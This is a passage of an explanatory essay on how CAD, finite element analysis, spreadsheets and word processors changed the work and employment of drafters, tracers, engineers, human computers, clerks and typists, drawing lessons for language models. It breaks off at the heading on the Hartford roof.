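# What CAD, Finite Element Analysis, Accounting Software and Word Processors Did to Skilled Jobs, and What That Suggests About Language Models

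## What were these tools, and who did the work before them?

Between the 1960s and the 1990s, four kinds of software spread through skilled office and technical work. Computer-aided design (CAD) programs produce engineering and architectural drawings. Finite element programs calculate whether a part or a building will bear its loads. Spreadsheets and accounting packages record and add up amounts of money, and word processors store and edit text. Before this software, people did the work by hand or with simple machines, in drawing offices, engineering departments, accounts departments and typing pools.

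Many observers expected the software to replace those people. Typists nearly disappeared and the numbers of drafters and accounting clerks fell, but the numbers of engineers and accountants grew. Language models are AI systems trained on text that now do parts of the same jobs, since they can write, calculate, program and reason in response to instructions. The older episodes are therefore evidence about what may happen when a machine takes over part of a skilled job.

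### The drawing office

Drafting turns an engineer's or architect's idea into a drawing exact enough to build from. Until the 1970s, people did this with pencil and paper at a drafting table, according to the careers publisher Vault.

An engineer decided what the product had to do, and a designer worked out how to arrange its parts. A drafter (a draughtsman in Britain, a draftsman in most American documents of the time) then made the exact drawings. *Employment Outlook For Technicians* (Rosen, 1953), a careers guide from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, listed the drafter's equipment as compasses, protractors, T-squares, special pencils and lettering pens. Drafters also calculated the weight and tensile strength of objects, and looked up tolerances, gear ratios and bolt sizes in engineering handbooks.

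The tracer came last, copying the drafter's plan in ink to make the final original. *Women working in Industry* (2018), a post on the blog of the Ballast Trust, a Scottish charity that rescues business archives, draws on the memories of Ann Wilson, who traced for the General Post Office for 29 years. Tracers pinned out a linen cloth, rubbed chalk into the weave and left it overnight. In the morning they slid the plan underneath and inked over its lines. An overfilled pen would run and spoil the drawing. Even this job involved more than copying, because some orders called for alterations or for a single drawing built up from several plans.

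In the United States, tracing was usually an entry-level job. Rosen described beginners who started as copyists or tracers, doing routine work, and could rise to detailer, junior draftsman, senior draftsman and chief draftsman. In the Scottish firms, tracing was a separate women's trade, with its own room and an apprenticeship that lasted from nine months to five years.

Architects' offices had a similar arrangement, except that drafting also trained newcomers to the profession. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Outlook Handbook* (1970), new architecture graduates usually began as junior draftsmen, filling in details on the working drawings that show the dimensions of every part of a building.

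### The engineering calculation office

Drawings showed what to build, but engineers also had to work out whether it would be strong enough. They used formulas, printed tables and the slide rule, a ruler with a sliding middle section used to multiply and divide by adding or subtracting lengths along logarithmic scales.

Technicians called engineering aids supported them. Rosen listed the slide rule and the micrometer among the aids' basic tools. Aids tested materials for stress, strain and impact, recorded the data, calculated weights and centres of gravity, and carried information between the engineering department and the drafting room. They started with routine tasks under close supervision and took on work that needed more judgement as they gained experience. Rosen argued for employing technicians on the grounds that engineers and scientists would produce more in total if somebody else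 did their routine tasks, and the same reasoning applies if a program does those tasks.

Before digital computers, the aircraft industry used analog computers, which represent a structure with physical components such as springs or electrical circuits. According to *Analysis companies* (Weisberg, 2023), most of these had difficulty with more than about 200 degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which the modelled structure could move. That is very few for an aircraft wing.

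### The accounts department

An accountant decided how a firm should keep its books, prepared and checked its financial statements, and advised managers on what the figures meant. Bookkeepers entered each sale, purchase and payment in journals and ledgers. Clerks handled narrower tasks, such as payroll or suppliers' invoices. Here, "accounting clerks" means both bookkeepers and these clerks. Official statistics also separate them from accountants. Hunt and Hunt's *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* places bookkeepers among clerical workers, alongside secretaries and typists, whereas accountants count as professionals.

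The word "spreadsheet" comes from this office. Power's *A Brief History of Spreadsheets* describes the original as a large sheet of paper, ruled into columns and rows, that showed costs, income and taxes side by side to help a manager make a decision.

Accounts work was also the most mechanised of the four kinds before the software arrived. Offices had used adding machines since the late nineteenth century. From the mid-1950s thousands of companies applied computers to clerical work, and the larger ones moved tasks such as billing and payroll into data processing centres away from the office. A small firm in 1975 still had a bookkeeper who worked with a ledger and a calculator.

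### The typing pool

A manager who wanted a letter dictated it or wrote it by hand, and somebody else typed it. The typist might be the manager's own secretary, who also answered the telephone, filed papers and sorted the post. In large companies, the typist might instead work in a pool, a room of people who typed for whichever manager needed them. *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work*, an essay in the newsletter Forklightning, links the growth of the secretary's occupation to the typewriter's mass adoption, and gives an estimate of five million machines sold by Underwood and other large makers between 1900 and 1930.

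In a Library of Congress blog post (2013), a writer recalled that in the late 1970s staff gave a secretary a handwritten draft and got back a typescript. The secretary often came to their desk first with the illegible words circled. Revision was the laborious part, because adding a paragraph to a finished page meant retyping at least that page.

Women made up 19 of every 20 secretaries, stenographers and typists, according to the US Women's Bureau (1957). *Computer Chips and Paper Clips* (1986), a report by a National Research Council panel, counted nearly 13 million American women in clerical work and called them the overwhelming majority of that workforce. By contrast, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that women made up about 4 percent of American architects in the late 1960s.

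Each of the four workplaces paired a professional with a support occupation. The engineer had drafters and tracers in one office and engineering aids in another, and the accountant had accounting clerks. Managers and typists fit this pattern a little loosely, since "manager" is a position and not a profession, but they divided the work in the same way. Professionals and support workers often fared differently once the software came, so a statement such as "spreadsheets were good for accounting jobs" can be true of accountants and false of bookkeepers.

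### The tools and their dates

Fan's *Drafter Using CAD, 1992* defines CAD as the use of computers to help create, modify, analyse or optimise a design. The first systems ran on mainframes or on minicomputers, smaller machines that a single department could own. The typical users were big manufacturers, especially of cars and aircraft. AutoCAD, first sold in late 1982, put drafting software on a personal computer.

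Finite element analysis divides an object into many small pieces and uses the mathematical relations between them to compute stresses and deflections. NASA commissioned the best-known early program, NASTRAN, in the 1960s and released it to outside users around 1970. Weisberg dates the first versions of two commercial rivals, ANSYS and MARC, to 1970 and 1972. These were specialists' tools, and many customers rented time on a mainframe to run them. In October 1994 the makers of ANSYS released a version tied to AutoCAD for $1,200.

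Electronic spreadsheets became cheap much sooner. Daniel Bricklin, a Harvard Business School student, conceived VisiCalc in 1978. It went on sale the next year and, by Power's account, sold about a million copies in total. Its successor, Lotus 1-2-3, brought its publisher $53 million in revenue in 1983 and $156 million in 1984. Accounting packages, which post entries to a ledger and produce invoices or payrolls, appeared for small computers in the late 1970s. Small firms took longer to adopt office computers. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985), a study for the US Congress, reported that small businesses were only beginning to automate their offices.

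"Word processor" has meant several things. IBM's magnetic-tape typewriter of 1964 recorded keystrokes and automatically retyped a corrected page at about 175 words a minute. It cost $7,875 in 1972. Dedicated word processors, computers built only for editing text, added a screen from 1972. In 1973, a Vydec model that showed a full page cost $18,000. The term later came to mean a program for a personal computer. *Word Processing Timeline* (Bergin, 2006) lists the first of these programs, Electric Pencil, ahead of WordStar, which sold for $495 plus $40 for the manual.

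The program was a small part of the total cost. Bergin gives a price of $3,995 for IBM's personal computer at its launch in 1981, and a printer good enough for business letters had cost $3,000 to $5,000 a few years earlier. The last column of the table is therefore a judgement about the total cost, and is rougher than the column before it.

| Tool | First available | Within reach of ordinary firms |
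|---|---|---|
| Mainframe and minicomputer CAD | About 1970 | Hardly ever; mostly large manufacturers |
| AutoCAD | 1982 | Mid-1980s |
| NASTRAN | About 1970 | Comparable programs by the mid-1990s |
| VisiCalc | 1979 | Early 1980s |
| Lotus 1-2-3 | 1983 | Mid-1980s |
| Small-business accounting packages | Late 1970s | Mid-1980s onwards |
| Magnetic-tape typewriters | 1964 | Hardly ever; mostly large offices |
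| Dedicated word processors with screens | 1972 | Early 1980s, at about $7,000 for a basic model |
| PC word processors | 1976 | Mid-1980s |

### Tasks, occupations and power tools

A task is one piece of work, such as posting an invoice or redrawing a part. An occupation is a set of tasks that the same person usually does and that official statistics count under one job title. Software takes over tasks, and the effect on an occupation depends partly on its other tasks.

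Tracing was an early task for American beginners on the way to becoming drafters, so a machine that copied drawings would have left the rest of their career path intact, but it was nearly the whole occupation for the women in a Scottish tracing office. Secretaries and typists differed in the same way. Walter Kleinschrod, who edited the trade magazine *Administrative Management*, quoted findings in the early 1970s that a general-purpose secretary might spend 19 percent of her time typing and proofreading and 2 percent taking dictation. A machine that halved typing time would have freed about a tenth of her week, but close to half the week of a pool typist, who did little else.

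Economists also describe the effects of a new tool in terms of substitutes and complements. Two things are substitutes if a fall in the price of one reduces demand for the other, as cheap calculators reduced demand for slide rules. They are complements if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, because each makes the other more valuable. The typewriter complemented the typist, whose occupation could hardly have existed without it.

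The same tool can complement some people's work and substitute for others'. *Office Technology* at Encyclopedia.com describes how word processing and spreadsheet packages allowed professional staff to produce their own reports without going to a central typing pool. The software complemented the professionals' knowledge by making it quicker to use, but it substituted for the typists' work. Both effects can also occur within one job. A spreadsheet replaces an accountant's arithmetic and makes the accountant's judgement about which figures to compare more useful.

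"Power tool" here means software that greatly speeds up part of a skilled job but needs a person to direct it and answer for the result. The name comes from workshop tools such as the electric saw, which cuts faster than a handsaw, though the carpenter still decides where to cut. Answering for the result is sometimes a legal matter. By 1970 every American state required architects to hold a licence, mainly to ensure that qualified people did work on which lives and property depended, and drafting software cannot hold a licence. A typist was responsible only for the accuracy of the copy, while the author of the letter answered for its contents.

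Much current use of language models fits this definition. An engineer can have a model write a short program, or an accountant can have it draft a note to a client, and each still chooses what to ask for and is responsible if the result is wrong. Like the spreadsheet and the PC word processor, language models are general-purpose tools that people without technical training can use at their own desks, and they take over some of the many tasks in a job. The definition fits less well when a language model works as an agent, carrying out a task of many steps by itself with software and other tools. An agent takes over some of the work of directing the task, which neither AutoCAD nor Lotus 1-2-3 did.

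## What did computer-aided design do to drafters and designers?

Anyone who wants a different drawing on paper or linen has to make the marks again. With CAD, the drafter picks points on a screen, or on a digitiser board that converts positions into coordinates. The program stores the drawing as a list of numbers, recording a line as the coordinates of its two ends and a circle as a centre and a radius. A plotter then puts the finished drawing on paper or film.

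Arithmetic can then do work that used to require redrawing. To double the size of a part, the program multiplies its coordinates by two. To repeat a bolt elsewhere on the sheet, it adds the same distance to each of its coordinates. In *The Impact of Electronics on the International Economic Setting*, a study for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), Kaplinsky (1982) describes a firm that had to resize a biscuit-making machine. Rescaling every component by hand took many hours of routine calculation, but the firm's CAD system did it almost instantly. Designers of industrial plants could also fetch a stored drawing of a hopper or conveyor belt and add it to a new layout.

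CAD sped up the first version of a drawing much less, because somebody still had to decide where every line went and enter it. Most users Kaplinsky visited felt CAD was seldom faster than hand drafting for original drawings. Ten years later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1992) still reported that an initial design took almost as long in CAD as on a drawing board.

CAD therefore saved the most time in offices that changed their drawings often. One designer of process plants revised certain drawings 8 to 12 times, which made paper drawings messy and prone to error. Almost all the users in Kaplinsky's study considered greater accuracy one of CAD's main advantages.

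### How much faster was it?

Kaplinsky, a researcher at the University of Sussex, visited 24 CAD users, 19 in Britain and five in the United States. He chose them from CAD vendors' customer lists, looking for a range of industries and for both unusually successful and unusually unsuccessful users.

Many of them had worked out a productivity ratio, which is the time a job took by the old method divided by the time it took with CAD. Most put their average near 3:1, so that three days' drawing took one. These are ten of the fifteen users whose figures he published:

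| Business | Country | Main use of CAD | Average productivity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | UK | Drafting | 6.6:1 |
| Process plant | UK | Design and drafting | 4:1 |
| Architecture | UK | Design | 3.5:1 |
| Aircraft | US | Design | 2.5:1 in 1979, 3.32:1 in 1980 |
| Plant design | UK | Drafting | 3:1 |
| Public utility | US | Drafting | 3:1 |
| Car components | UK | Design | 3:1 after 12 months |
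| Cars | UK | Design and drafting | 2.78:1 after 6 months |
| Integrated circuits | US | Design | 2:1 after 6 months |
| Petroleum exploration | UK | Design | 2:1 |

Output with CAD typically took a month to match output at the drawing board. It then rose slowly until about the fifth month, when firms reorganised their procedures around the system, and reached the 3:1 average by the tenth month.

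The ratio also varied widely between drawings, from 1:1 to 20:1 at the plant design firm. Users frequently reported gains above 20:1 for modifications to existing drawings, and one calculated 100:1.

Such large gains on revisions are consistent with an average of only 3:1 if new drawing was no faster with CAD. Suppose a job takes ten hours by hand, four on new drawing and six on revisions. At 1:1, the new drawing still takes four hours, and at 20:1, the revisions take 0.3 hours. The whole job now takes 4.3 hours, an overall ratio of only 2.3:1. Even if the revisions took no time, the ratio could not rise above 2.5:1, because the four hours of new drawing would remain. At the same ratios for new drawing and revisions, an office that gained 3:1 overall must previously have spent about 70 percent of its drawing time on revisions.

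These figures need some caution because they are the users' own estimates, and the users were firms that had already judged CAD worth buying when a basic system with two terminals cost at least $160,000. Kaplinsky thought that CAD seldom paid for itself in an office with fewer than ten design staff, so the ratios apply better to large offices than to small ones.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1992) called the gains "relatively modest", partly because CAD made it easy to produce more variations of a design, so people asked for more of them. The overall gains can be modest even if each drawing takes much less time. If each drawing takes a third of the time but an architect asks for three versions of a plan where one used to be enough, the drafter is as busy as before.

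### Fewer drafters or more drawings

At a productivity ratio of 3:1, a firm needs only a third of the drafting hours to produce the same drawings. One large user in the UNIDO study estimated that CAD would displace about two thirds of its drafters before 1985. Another had already displaced 25 percent of its drafters, and cut its design and drafting staff by a further 15 percent after storing its designs in the computer's memory.

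Other firms preferred to produce more drawings with the staff they had. Several kept their permanent drafters and made much less use of contract drafters, who cost about twice as much. Kaplinsky concluded that contract drafters had so far suffered most of the job losses. A firm could therefore truthfully report that none of its employees had lost a job to CAD, even if its contract drafters had lost work.

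Tupperware, the maker of plastic food containers, employed more drafters after it adopted CAD. The company explained that its drafting department could now produce more, according to *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1984). The evidence is thin: a footnote citing a newspaper article, with no numbers. It shows that a firm could respond to faster drafting by wanting more of it, but not how many firms did. The Office of Technology Assessment expected CAD to reduce the demand for drafters unless design activity grew substantially.

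Cheaper drawings could have only a limited effect on sales of the things drawn. Kaplinsky estimated that design averaged about 15 percent of total production costs, and drafting was only part of design. Extra demand for drafting work therefore had to come mainly from firms that wanted more versions, more checks or faster changes.

Some firms did use the time this way. The National Research Council's *Computer Integration of Engineering Design and Production* (1984) drew on visits to five leading American manufacturers, including General Motors and the tractor maker Deere. Representative results were a 5 to 20 percent fall in personnel costs and a 3-fold to 35-fold increase in how extensively or deeply engineers could analyse a design in the same time or less. The five firms had spent 10 to 20 years linking their design and production computers, so CAD was only part of the cause.

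CAD changed the working day for the drafters who stayed. Many managers complained to Kaplinsky that drafters spent only about 30 percent of their time drawing and much of the rest in discussion. Work at a CAD terminal was more solitary, and the terminal prompted the operator for the next step. Each drafter's equipment had once cost about $2,000 and now cost more than $100,000, so firms, especially in the United States, ran drafting in shifts to keep the machines busy.

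### Employment and pay

In 1983 the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected high technology to worsen job prospects, especially for drafters. But American drafters still held about 326,000 jobs in 1990, and the bureau found that CAD had not reduced their employment in most of the places that had installed it. One reason so many jobs remained is that much drafting was still done by hand in the early 1990s, partly because of CAD's price and partly because firms had trouble adapting their procedures to stored drawings.

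Comparing employment by occupation across 1980 is risky because the figures for the 1970s and the 1980s come from two kinds of count. Carey (1981), an economist at the bureau, notes that its earlier tables relied on the census taken every ten years.

The number of drafters fell after 1990. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the counts in successive editions of its handbook, including one with figures for 2002, the 2008–09 edition of *Drafters*, a later *Drafters* with figures for 2010, and the *Drafters* of August 2026. *Drafting Technology*, a course page from the college Athens Tech, repeats the bureau's count for 2012, and a later version repeats the one for 2019.

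| Year | Drafters' jobs | Median annual pay | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 326,000 | $25,900 | Older occupational codes; pay is for full-time, year-round workers |
| 2002 | 216,000 | $37,330 to $41,090, depending on specialty | New codes; no class for "all other" drafters |
| 2006 | 253,000 | $41,960 to $46,830, depending on specialty | Includes 25,000 "all other" drafters |
| 2010 | 205,100 | $47,880 | |
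| 2012 | 199,800 | | |
| 2019 | 200,900 | | |
| 2025 | 180,200 | $68,090 | Includes 15,200 "all other" drafters |

The 2025 count is 45 percent below the 1990 count, but changes in definition make it uncertain how employment moved between those years. Much of the apparent recovery from 2002 to 2006 comes from the "all other" class. *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004*, another bureau publication, lists 22,620 drafters in that class. Adding them to the 2002 figure gives about 239,000, which is roughly a quarter below the 1990 count and leaves only a small rise by 2006. Some of the fall from 1990 to 2002 may be due to the change in occupational codes between those years.

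A second series, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* (2020), comes from a survey of households. It leaves out part-time and self-employed drafters, so its figures are lower. It puts the number of drafters at 185,000 in 2000, 206,000 at the peak in 2002, 154,000 in 2006, 118,000 in 2010 and 104,000 in 2019. The figures also fluctuate, rising from 93,000 in 2016 to 122,000 in 2017, so no single year deserves much weight.

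The two series differ for 2002 to 2006, when the household survey figures fell by a quarter and the handbook figures did not fall. Both fell sharply between 2006 and 2010, by 19 percent in the handbook and 23 percent in the household survey. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the decline began sometime between 1990 and the early 2000s and was well under way by 2010. Even 1990 was about twenty years after the first commercial CAD systems and eight years after AutoCAD.

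Pay held up better than employment. Between 2002 and 2025, median pay rose by 77 percent for architectural and civil drafters, 76 percent for mechanical drafters and 87 percent for electrical and electronics drafters. US consumer prices rose by nearly 80 percent over the same years, so for most drafters, median pay bought about as much in 2025 as in 2002. The median drafter earned about a third more than the median American worker in 2025. These figures cover only people who were still drafters. If the less skilled left first, the median would have held up even if no individual drafter had done well.

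The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 181,400 jobs for drafters in 2035, 1 percent more than ten years earlier. In this projection, 5 percent growth among architectural and civil drafters offsets declines in every other specialty. According to the bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026), the method assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and the results are a scenario, not a forecast. Past projections for drafters have been too high. The 2008–09 edition of *Drafters* projected 268,000 jobs for 2016, about 67,000 more than the bureau counted in 2019.

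The professions that drafters served are doing better than drafting. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Architects* reports that architects held 123,600 jobs in 2024, with median pay of $96,690, and projects 4 percent growth by 2034. Architects now outnumber architectural and civil drafters, who held 104,100 jobs in 2025 and also work for civil engineers. One year's count cannot show whether the number of architects rose as the number of drafters fell. The number of engineers did rise, and the Office of Technology Assessment observed in 1984 that employers had hired more of them as CAD made design easier and cheaper.

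### Engineers who draw and drafters who design

CAD also changed who did the drawing. A productivity ratio does not capture this change because it measures only how much faster a drafter works.

In *The Catch-Up Game*, Walther (2007), a Canadian consulting engineer, describes how a paper plan used to go back and forth between engineer and drafter until it was complete. Early CAD replaced the drafter's ink and plastic film but did not change this process.

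Software companies then began selling add-ons for the drafting software that performed design tasks for particular fields, such as land development or electrical work. With design functions in the program they already used, drafters took on some of the design. Engineers and designers started using the same program to produce their own drawings. Walther notes that the "D" in CAD, which once stood for drafting, came to stand for design.

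CAD could make it quicker for engineers to change a drawing themselves than to delegate the change to a drafter. Suppose that a change takes an hour to draw by hand, and that marking it up for a drafter and checking the result takes the engineer ten minutes. Delegating saves the engineer fifty minutes. With a productivity gain of 20:1, the engineer could make the same change in three minutes, which is less time than delegating it takes. But the engineer needs a terminal and the skill to use it, and in 1982 terminals were too expensive to give to people who drew only occasionally. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that wider access to terminals and easier software would weaken the case for leaving drafting to specialists. Cheap personal computers later provided both.

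Engineers mostly took over drafters' simple tasks. In its 2004–05 handbook, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected architects' and engineers' use of CAD to limit demand for less skilled drafters. It also reported that drafters were increasingly doing work that had belonged to engineers and architects, which added to demand for drafters. In the newest edition, the Bureau still says that CAD allows engineers and architects to do many tasks that drafters used to do, but it no longer mentions drafters taking on engineers' and architects' work.

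Drafters who used CAD also needed to know more than early predictions suggested. Kaplinsky concluded that CAD made drafting skills unnecessary while design skills remained essential, and managers told him that the system could make a good operator out of a bad drafter. By drafting skills he meant layout and lettering by hand, which CAD did replace. Some people expected a new, simpler occupation, "CAD operator," to replace the drafter. By 1992 the Bureau of Labor Statistics had rejected this idea, because a person who drew with CAD still needed to know everything a traditional drafter knew, such as how builders put a structure together or what kind of fasteners a machine requires.

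The employment figures are harder to interpret because the two jobs have merged. A drafter who takes on enough design work may become a "designer" or an "engineering technician", and the statistics then show one fewer drafter even though the same person is still doing the work. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that such changes could happen informally and might not appear in job titles. Some of the decline since 1990 is probably relabelling, but the official counts don't show how much.

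### Building models, offshoring and other causes

In ordinary CAD, a plan and a section of the same building are separate drawings, so moving a wall means changing both. Building information modelling (BIM) starts from a three-dimensional digital model that architects, engineers, drafters and construction managers share. The software produces the plans and sections from the model, so one change to the model updates them all. Walther described the same approach in engineering, called model-based design, and pointed out that the labels also update automatically.

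This affects even the first drawing, which earlier CAD had barely sped up. If the designer has to build the model anyway, the drawings are a by-product. Walther thought the approach had already greatly reduced the need for a full-time drafter on a project and, looking five or ten years ahead, that the traditional role would eventually disappear. Nearly twenty years later, drafters still hold 180,200 jobs in the United States.

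Offshoring also depends on drawings being stored as files. A firm can send a CAD file abroad in seconds and get it back the next day, which was impractical with drawings on linen. The 2008–09 edition of *Drafters* projected that offshoring would slow employment growth, but gave no estimate of the number of jobs involved. Offshoring enough work to slow that growth would hardly be possible without CAD, so offshoring is partly an effect of CAD rather than a rival explanation.

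The bureau's figures for each specialty give some idea of how much BIM can explain:

| Specialty | Jobs in 2006 | Jobs in 2025 | Change | Projected for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural and civil | 116,000 | 104,100 | −10% | 109,500 |
| Mechanical | 78,000 | 42,100 | −46% | 39,600 |
| Electrical and electronics | 35,000 | 18,900 | −46% | 18,200 |
| All other | 25,000 | 15,200 | −39% | 14,100 |

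BIM is a technology for buildings and other structures, yet the drafters who draw those lost the smallest share of their jobs. Mechanical drafters alone account for about half of the total loss. BIM may have held back the growth of architectural drafting, but it cannot be the main reason drafting as a whole shrank after 2006. The Bureau of Labor Statistics suggests that architectural and civil drafters fared better because they are more involved in the early stages of design.

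Employment by industry also suggests that drafting jobs fell more in manufacturing than in engineering and architectural firms. In 1990, durable goods manufacturing and engineering and architectural services each employed about a third of drafters, or roughly 109,000. Applying the bureau's later percentages to its totals gives about 63,000 drafters in all manufacturing in 2006 and 38,000 in 2025. Engineering and architectural firms had about 124,000 in 2006 and 88,000 in 2025. These figures are rough because the percentages are rounded and the definition of a drafter changed after 1990.

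CAD went from partial to nearly universal use between 1990 and the early 2000s. Over roughly the same period, drafting jobs grew in engineering and architectural firms and fell sharply in manufacturing. If faster drawing alone had destroyed these jobs, engineering and architectural firms should have lost them too. Some of their growth may be work that manufacturers outsourced, which the Office of Technology Assessment had considered possible. The 2008–09 edition of *Drafters* also attributed slow job growth to the concentration of drafters in stagnant or declining manufacturing industries.

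The recession of 2007 to 2009 explains the timing of the steepest measured fall, since employers lay off drafters when fewer construction and manufacturing projects start. But the recession does not explain why the jobs failed to return. The handbook count was about 4,000 lower in 2019 than in 2010, despite a decade of economic growth, and it fell by another 20,000 by 2025. That pattern fits an occupation whose simpler tasks had moved to engineers and architects, who had no reason to give them back when business recovered.

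## What did finite element analysis do to structural engineers?

Structural engineers calculate how far each piece of a structure moves under load, and whether the stress in it (the force per unit of area) is more than the material can bear. Finite element programs gradually took over most of this arithmetic from the 1970s onwards. Engineers still had to describe the structure to the program and decide whether to believe the results.

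### How the method works

Engineers have formulas for simple shapes, such as a straight beam, but not for a whole aircraft wing. The finite element method therefore divides the wing into pieces, called elements, that are simple enough for a formula. Neighbouring elements join at points called nodes.

Take a steel rod 20 metres long, fixed to a wall at one end. The half nearer the wall is thicker. A force of 1,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 100-kilogram person, pulls on the free end.

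1. **Divide the structure.** Each half of the rod is one element. Node 1 is at the wall, node 2 is where the halves join, and node 3 is the free end.
2. **Write each element's stiffness.** This is the force needed to stretch it by one millimetre. It equals the stiffness of steel (about 200,000 newtons per square millimetre) times the element's cross-section, divided by its length. The thick half has a cross-section of 100 square millimetres, so its stiffness is 200,000 × 100 ÷ 10,000 = 2,000 N/mm. The thin half has half the cross-section and a stiffness of 1,000 N/mm.
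3. **Assemble the equations.** The forces at each node must balance. If node 2 moves by *u*₂ and node 3 by *u*₃, the thick half pulls node 2 back with a force of 2,000*u*₂, and the thin half pulls it forward with 1,000(*u*₃ − *u*₂). Setting these equal gives 3,000*u*₂ − 1,000*u*₃ = 0. At node 3, the thin half must balance the outside pull, so 1,000(*u*₃ − *u*₂) = 1,000.
4. **Solve for the movements.** The first equation gives *u*₃ = 3*u*₂. Putting that into the second gives *u*₂ = 0.5 mm and *u*₃ = 1.5 mm.
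5. **Derive the stresses.** The thick half has stretched by 0.5 mm and the thin half by 1 mm, so each carries 1,000 newtons. Dividing by the cross-sections gives a stress of 10 N/mm² in the thick half and 20 N/mm² in the thin half.

A real structure has thousands of nodes. Most of them touch several elements and can move in several directions, so the program has to solve thousands of equations together. Solving a full set of *n* equations by elimination takes about *n*³/3 multiplications, or about 330,000 for 100 equations. A person taking ten seconds per multiplication would need more than 900 hours. Structural equations contain many zeros, which shortens the work, but large problems are still impractical by hand.

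The answer for the rod is exact because each half stretches evenly along its length. In a curved concrete wall, the stress varies within an element, and the program can only approximate it with a simple pattern. Smaller elements usually make the result more accurate but take more computing time. The engineer therefore has to judge where the mesh, the arrangement of elements, needs to be fine.

### Calculation by hand

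Before they had these programs, engineers relied on methods that avoided solving many equations at once. A common one for building frames was moment distribution, which the American engineer Hardy Cross published in 1930. A moment is the turning effect of a force.

The engineer first imagines every joint of the frame clamped so that it cannot rotate, and uses standard formulas to find the moments at the ends of each loaded beam. The engineer then releases one joint. Suppose the moments there are out of balance by 90 units, and the joint connects two beams, one twice as stiff as the other. The stiffer beam takes 60 units and the other takes 30, and half of each share carries over to that beam's far end. The engineer clamps the joint again, releases the next one, and repeats this around the frame until the corrections are too small to matter.

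Moment distribution suits beams and columns, but not a continuous wall or shell. In *How Engineering Software Has Changed The Way We Work*, Hanson (2006) says many structural engineers kept using it to avoid paying for mainframe time. Hanson, a structural engineer, recalls that they had to understand every number to continue the design. They also had to decide how forces would flow through a structure before they analysed it. With a finite element program, an engineer can get a full set of stresses without deciding this first.

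### The human computers

In many structural offices, engineers and their aids did the arithmetic. In aeronautical research, it was a separate occupation, and the people who did it were called computers until the name passed to electronic machines.

The Langley laboratory in Virginia, which later became part of NASA, set up its first pool of human computers, five women, in 1935. By 1946 it had trained about 400, according to *When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (McLennan and Gainer, 2012). The women read pressures from photographs of wind tunnel instruments, ran calculations with slide rules and mechanical calculators, and plotted the results. Engineers had previously done this work themselves. According to a 1942 document, the computers did more in a morning than an engineer alone could finish in a day.

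Most of the women had degrees, but in the 1940s a junior computer earned $1,440 a year, while a junior engineer earned $2,600. Former computers recalled that Langley often hired men with similar qualifications as junior engineers. The computers still earned more than secretaries and typists, and their work took skill and judgement, according to Smithsonian magazine's *"Hidden Figures" and Human Computers* (2018).

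The occupation of human computer did disappear, because electronic computers replaced the people who did it. The same machines made the finite element method practical, but finite element programs were not the main cause, because most of Langley's human computers analysed wind tunnel data rather than stresses in structures. The change took more than twenty years. Langley acquired an electronic computer in 1947 but still hired Christine Darden as a human computer in 1967.

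Some of the women moved into the work that replaced theirs. Sara Bullock headed the group that programmed the 1947 machine. Dorothy Vaughan, who had managed Langley's segregated group of African American computers, became an expert in the programming language FORTRAN, as the Computer History Museum's *Hidden Figures No Longer* recounts. Darden earned a doctorate and became an engineer. These are the best-known careers, and they do not show what happened to most of the other women.

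### What engineers did with the time

The early programs saved less time than their fast arithmetic suggests, because people still had to prepare the data by hand. An engineer drew a grid over a paper drawing, divided the part into elements and wrote the details of each on a coding sheet. A keypunch operator then typed the sheets onto cards. Weisberg estimates that a first analysis of a part with 1,000 elements took several weeks, and each later one took several days. A small mistake in the data could waste an expensive computer run.

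In the mid-1970s, highly educated engineers and mathematicians, often with doctorates, did most of the analysis. By the mid-1980s, most CAD vendors offered programs that generated the mesh with little help from the user. Design engineers later began running analyses themselves, although specialists still handled the difficult ones.

Engineers used much of the extra capacity to check more situations. Once a program has assembled the equations, a new load changes only one side of them. If the pull on the steel rod doubles, the stiffnesses stay the same and only the 1,000 in the last equation changes. Testing a building for wind from another direction therefore takes little extra computation. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) reports that for the concrete oil platforms Norway built in the 1970s and 1980s, engineers could check several thousand places for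 several hundred combinations of loads, which makes at least several hundred thousand checks.

More precise results also encouraged lighter structures. The designers of one platform specified outer walls 490 mm thick instead of 500 mm. The engineer Henry Petroski pointed out the danger of designing lighter structures in 1985. Designers who calculated by hand had settled for somewhat heavy structures, which were probably extra safe, but a structure with every part as light as the rules allow has little room for error.

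Some industries built fewer prototypes. Weisberg reports that carmakers came to do most of their crash analysis by computer instead of by crashing physical prototypes.

Engineers also compared more designs. For the China Zun tower in Beijing, a system with about 1,000 adjustable parameters could generate hundreds of structural models, each with 400,000 variables, according to *Software and engineers must evolve together* by Liu, an engineer at the design firm Arup. Liu adds that many structural engineers now spend more time on coordination and updating models than on structural theory.

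Clients probably received part of the benefit. Zak Kostura, also of Arup, argued in a 2021 interview (Solomon, *Automation and the Future of Structural Engineering*) that simpler design work lets engineers try more versions. But he expected profit margins on conventional design to keep shrinking. If competition pushes fees down as work gets faster, engineers have to do more of it to earn the same.

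### How many engineers there are

Engineers held about 1.2 million jobs in the United States in the early 1980s, about 1.5 million in 2006 and about 1.7 million in the mid-2020s, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The comparison is approximate because the bureau has changed how it defines and counts occupations. Engineering jobs grew by about 40 percent over the whole period while total American employment grew by about 60 percent, so engineering did not grow as a share of all jobs.

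Very little of this growth can be credited to finite element analysis. The total includes electrical, chemical and industrial engineers, many of whom never calculate the strength of a structure. The bureau counts structural engineers as civil engineers, a group that also includes people who design roads and water systems. Civil engineers held about 200,000 jobs in 1990 and well over 300,000 by the mid-2020s, but their numbers depend heavily on how much a country builds. Nearly every firm adopted the software, so there is no large comparison group of similar engineers who worked without it.

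The figures rule out the simplest prediction, that few engineers would remain once a machine did their calculations. They cannot show whether there would have been more or fewer engineers without the machine.

### The Hartford roof

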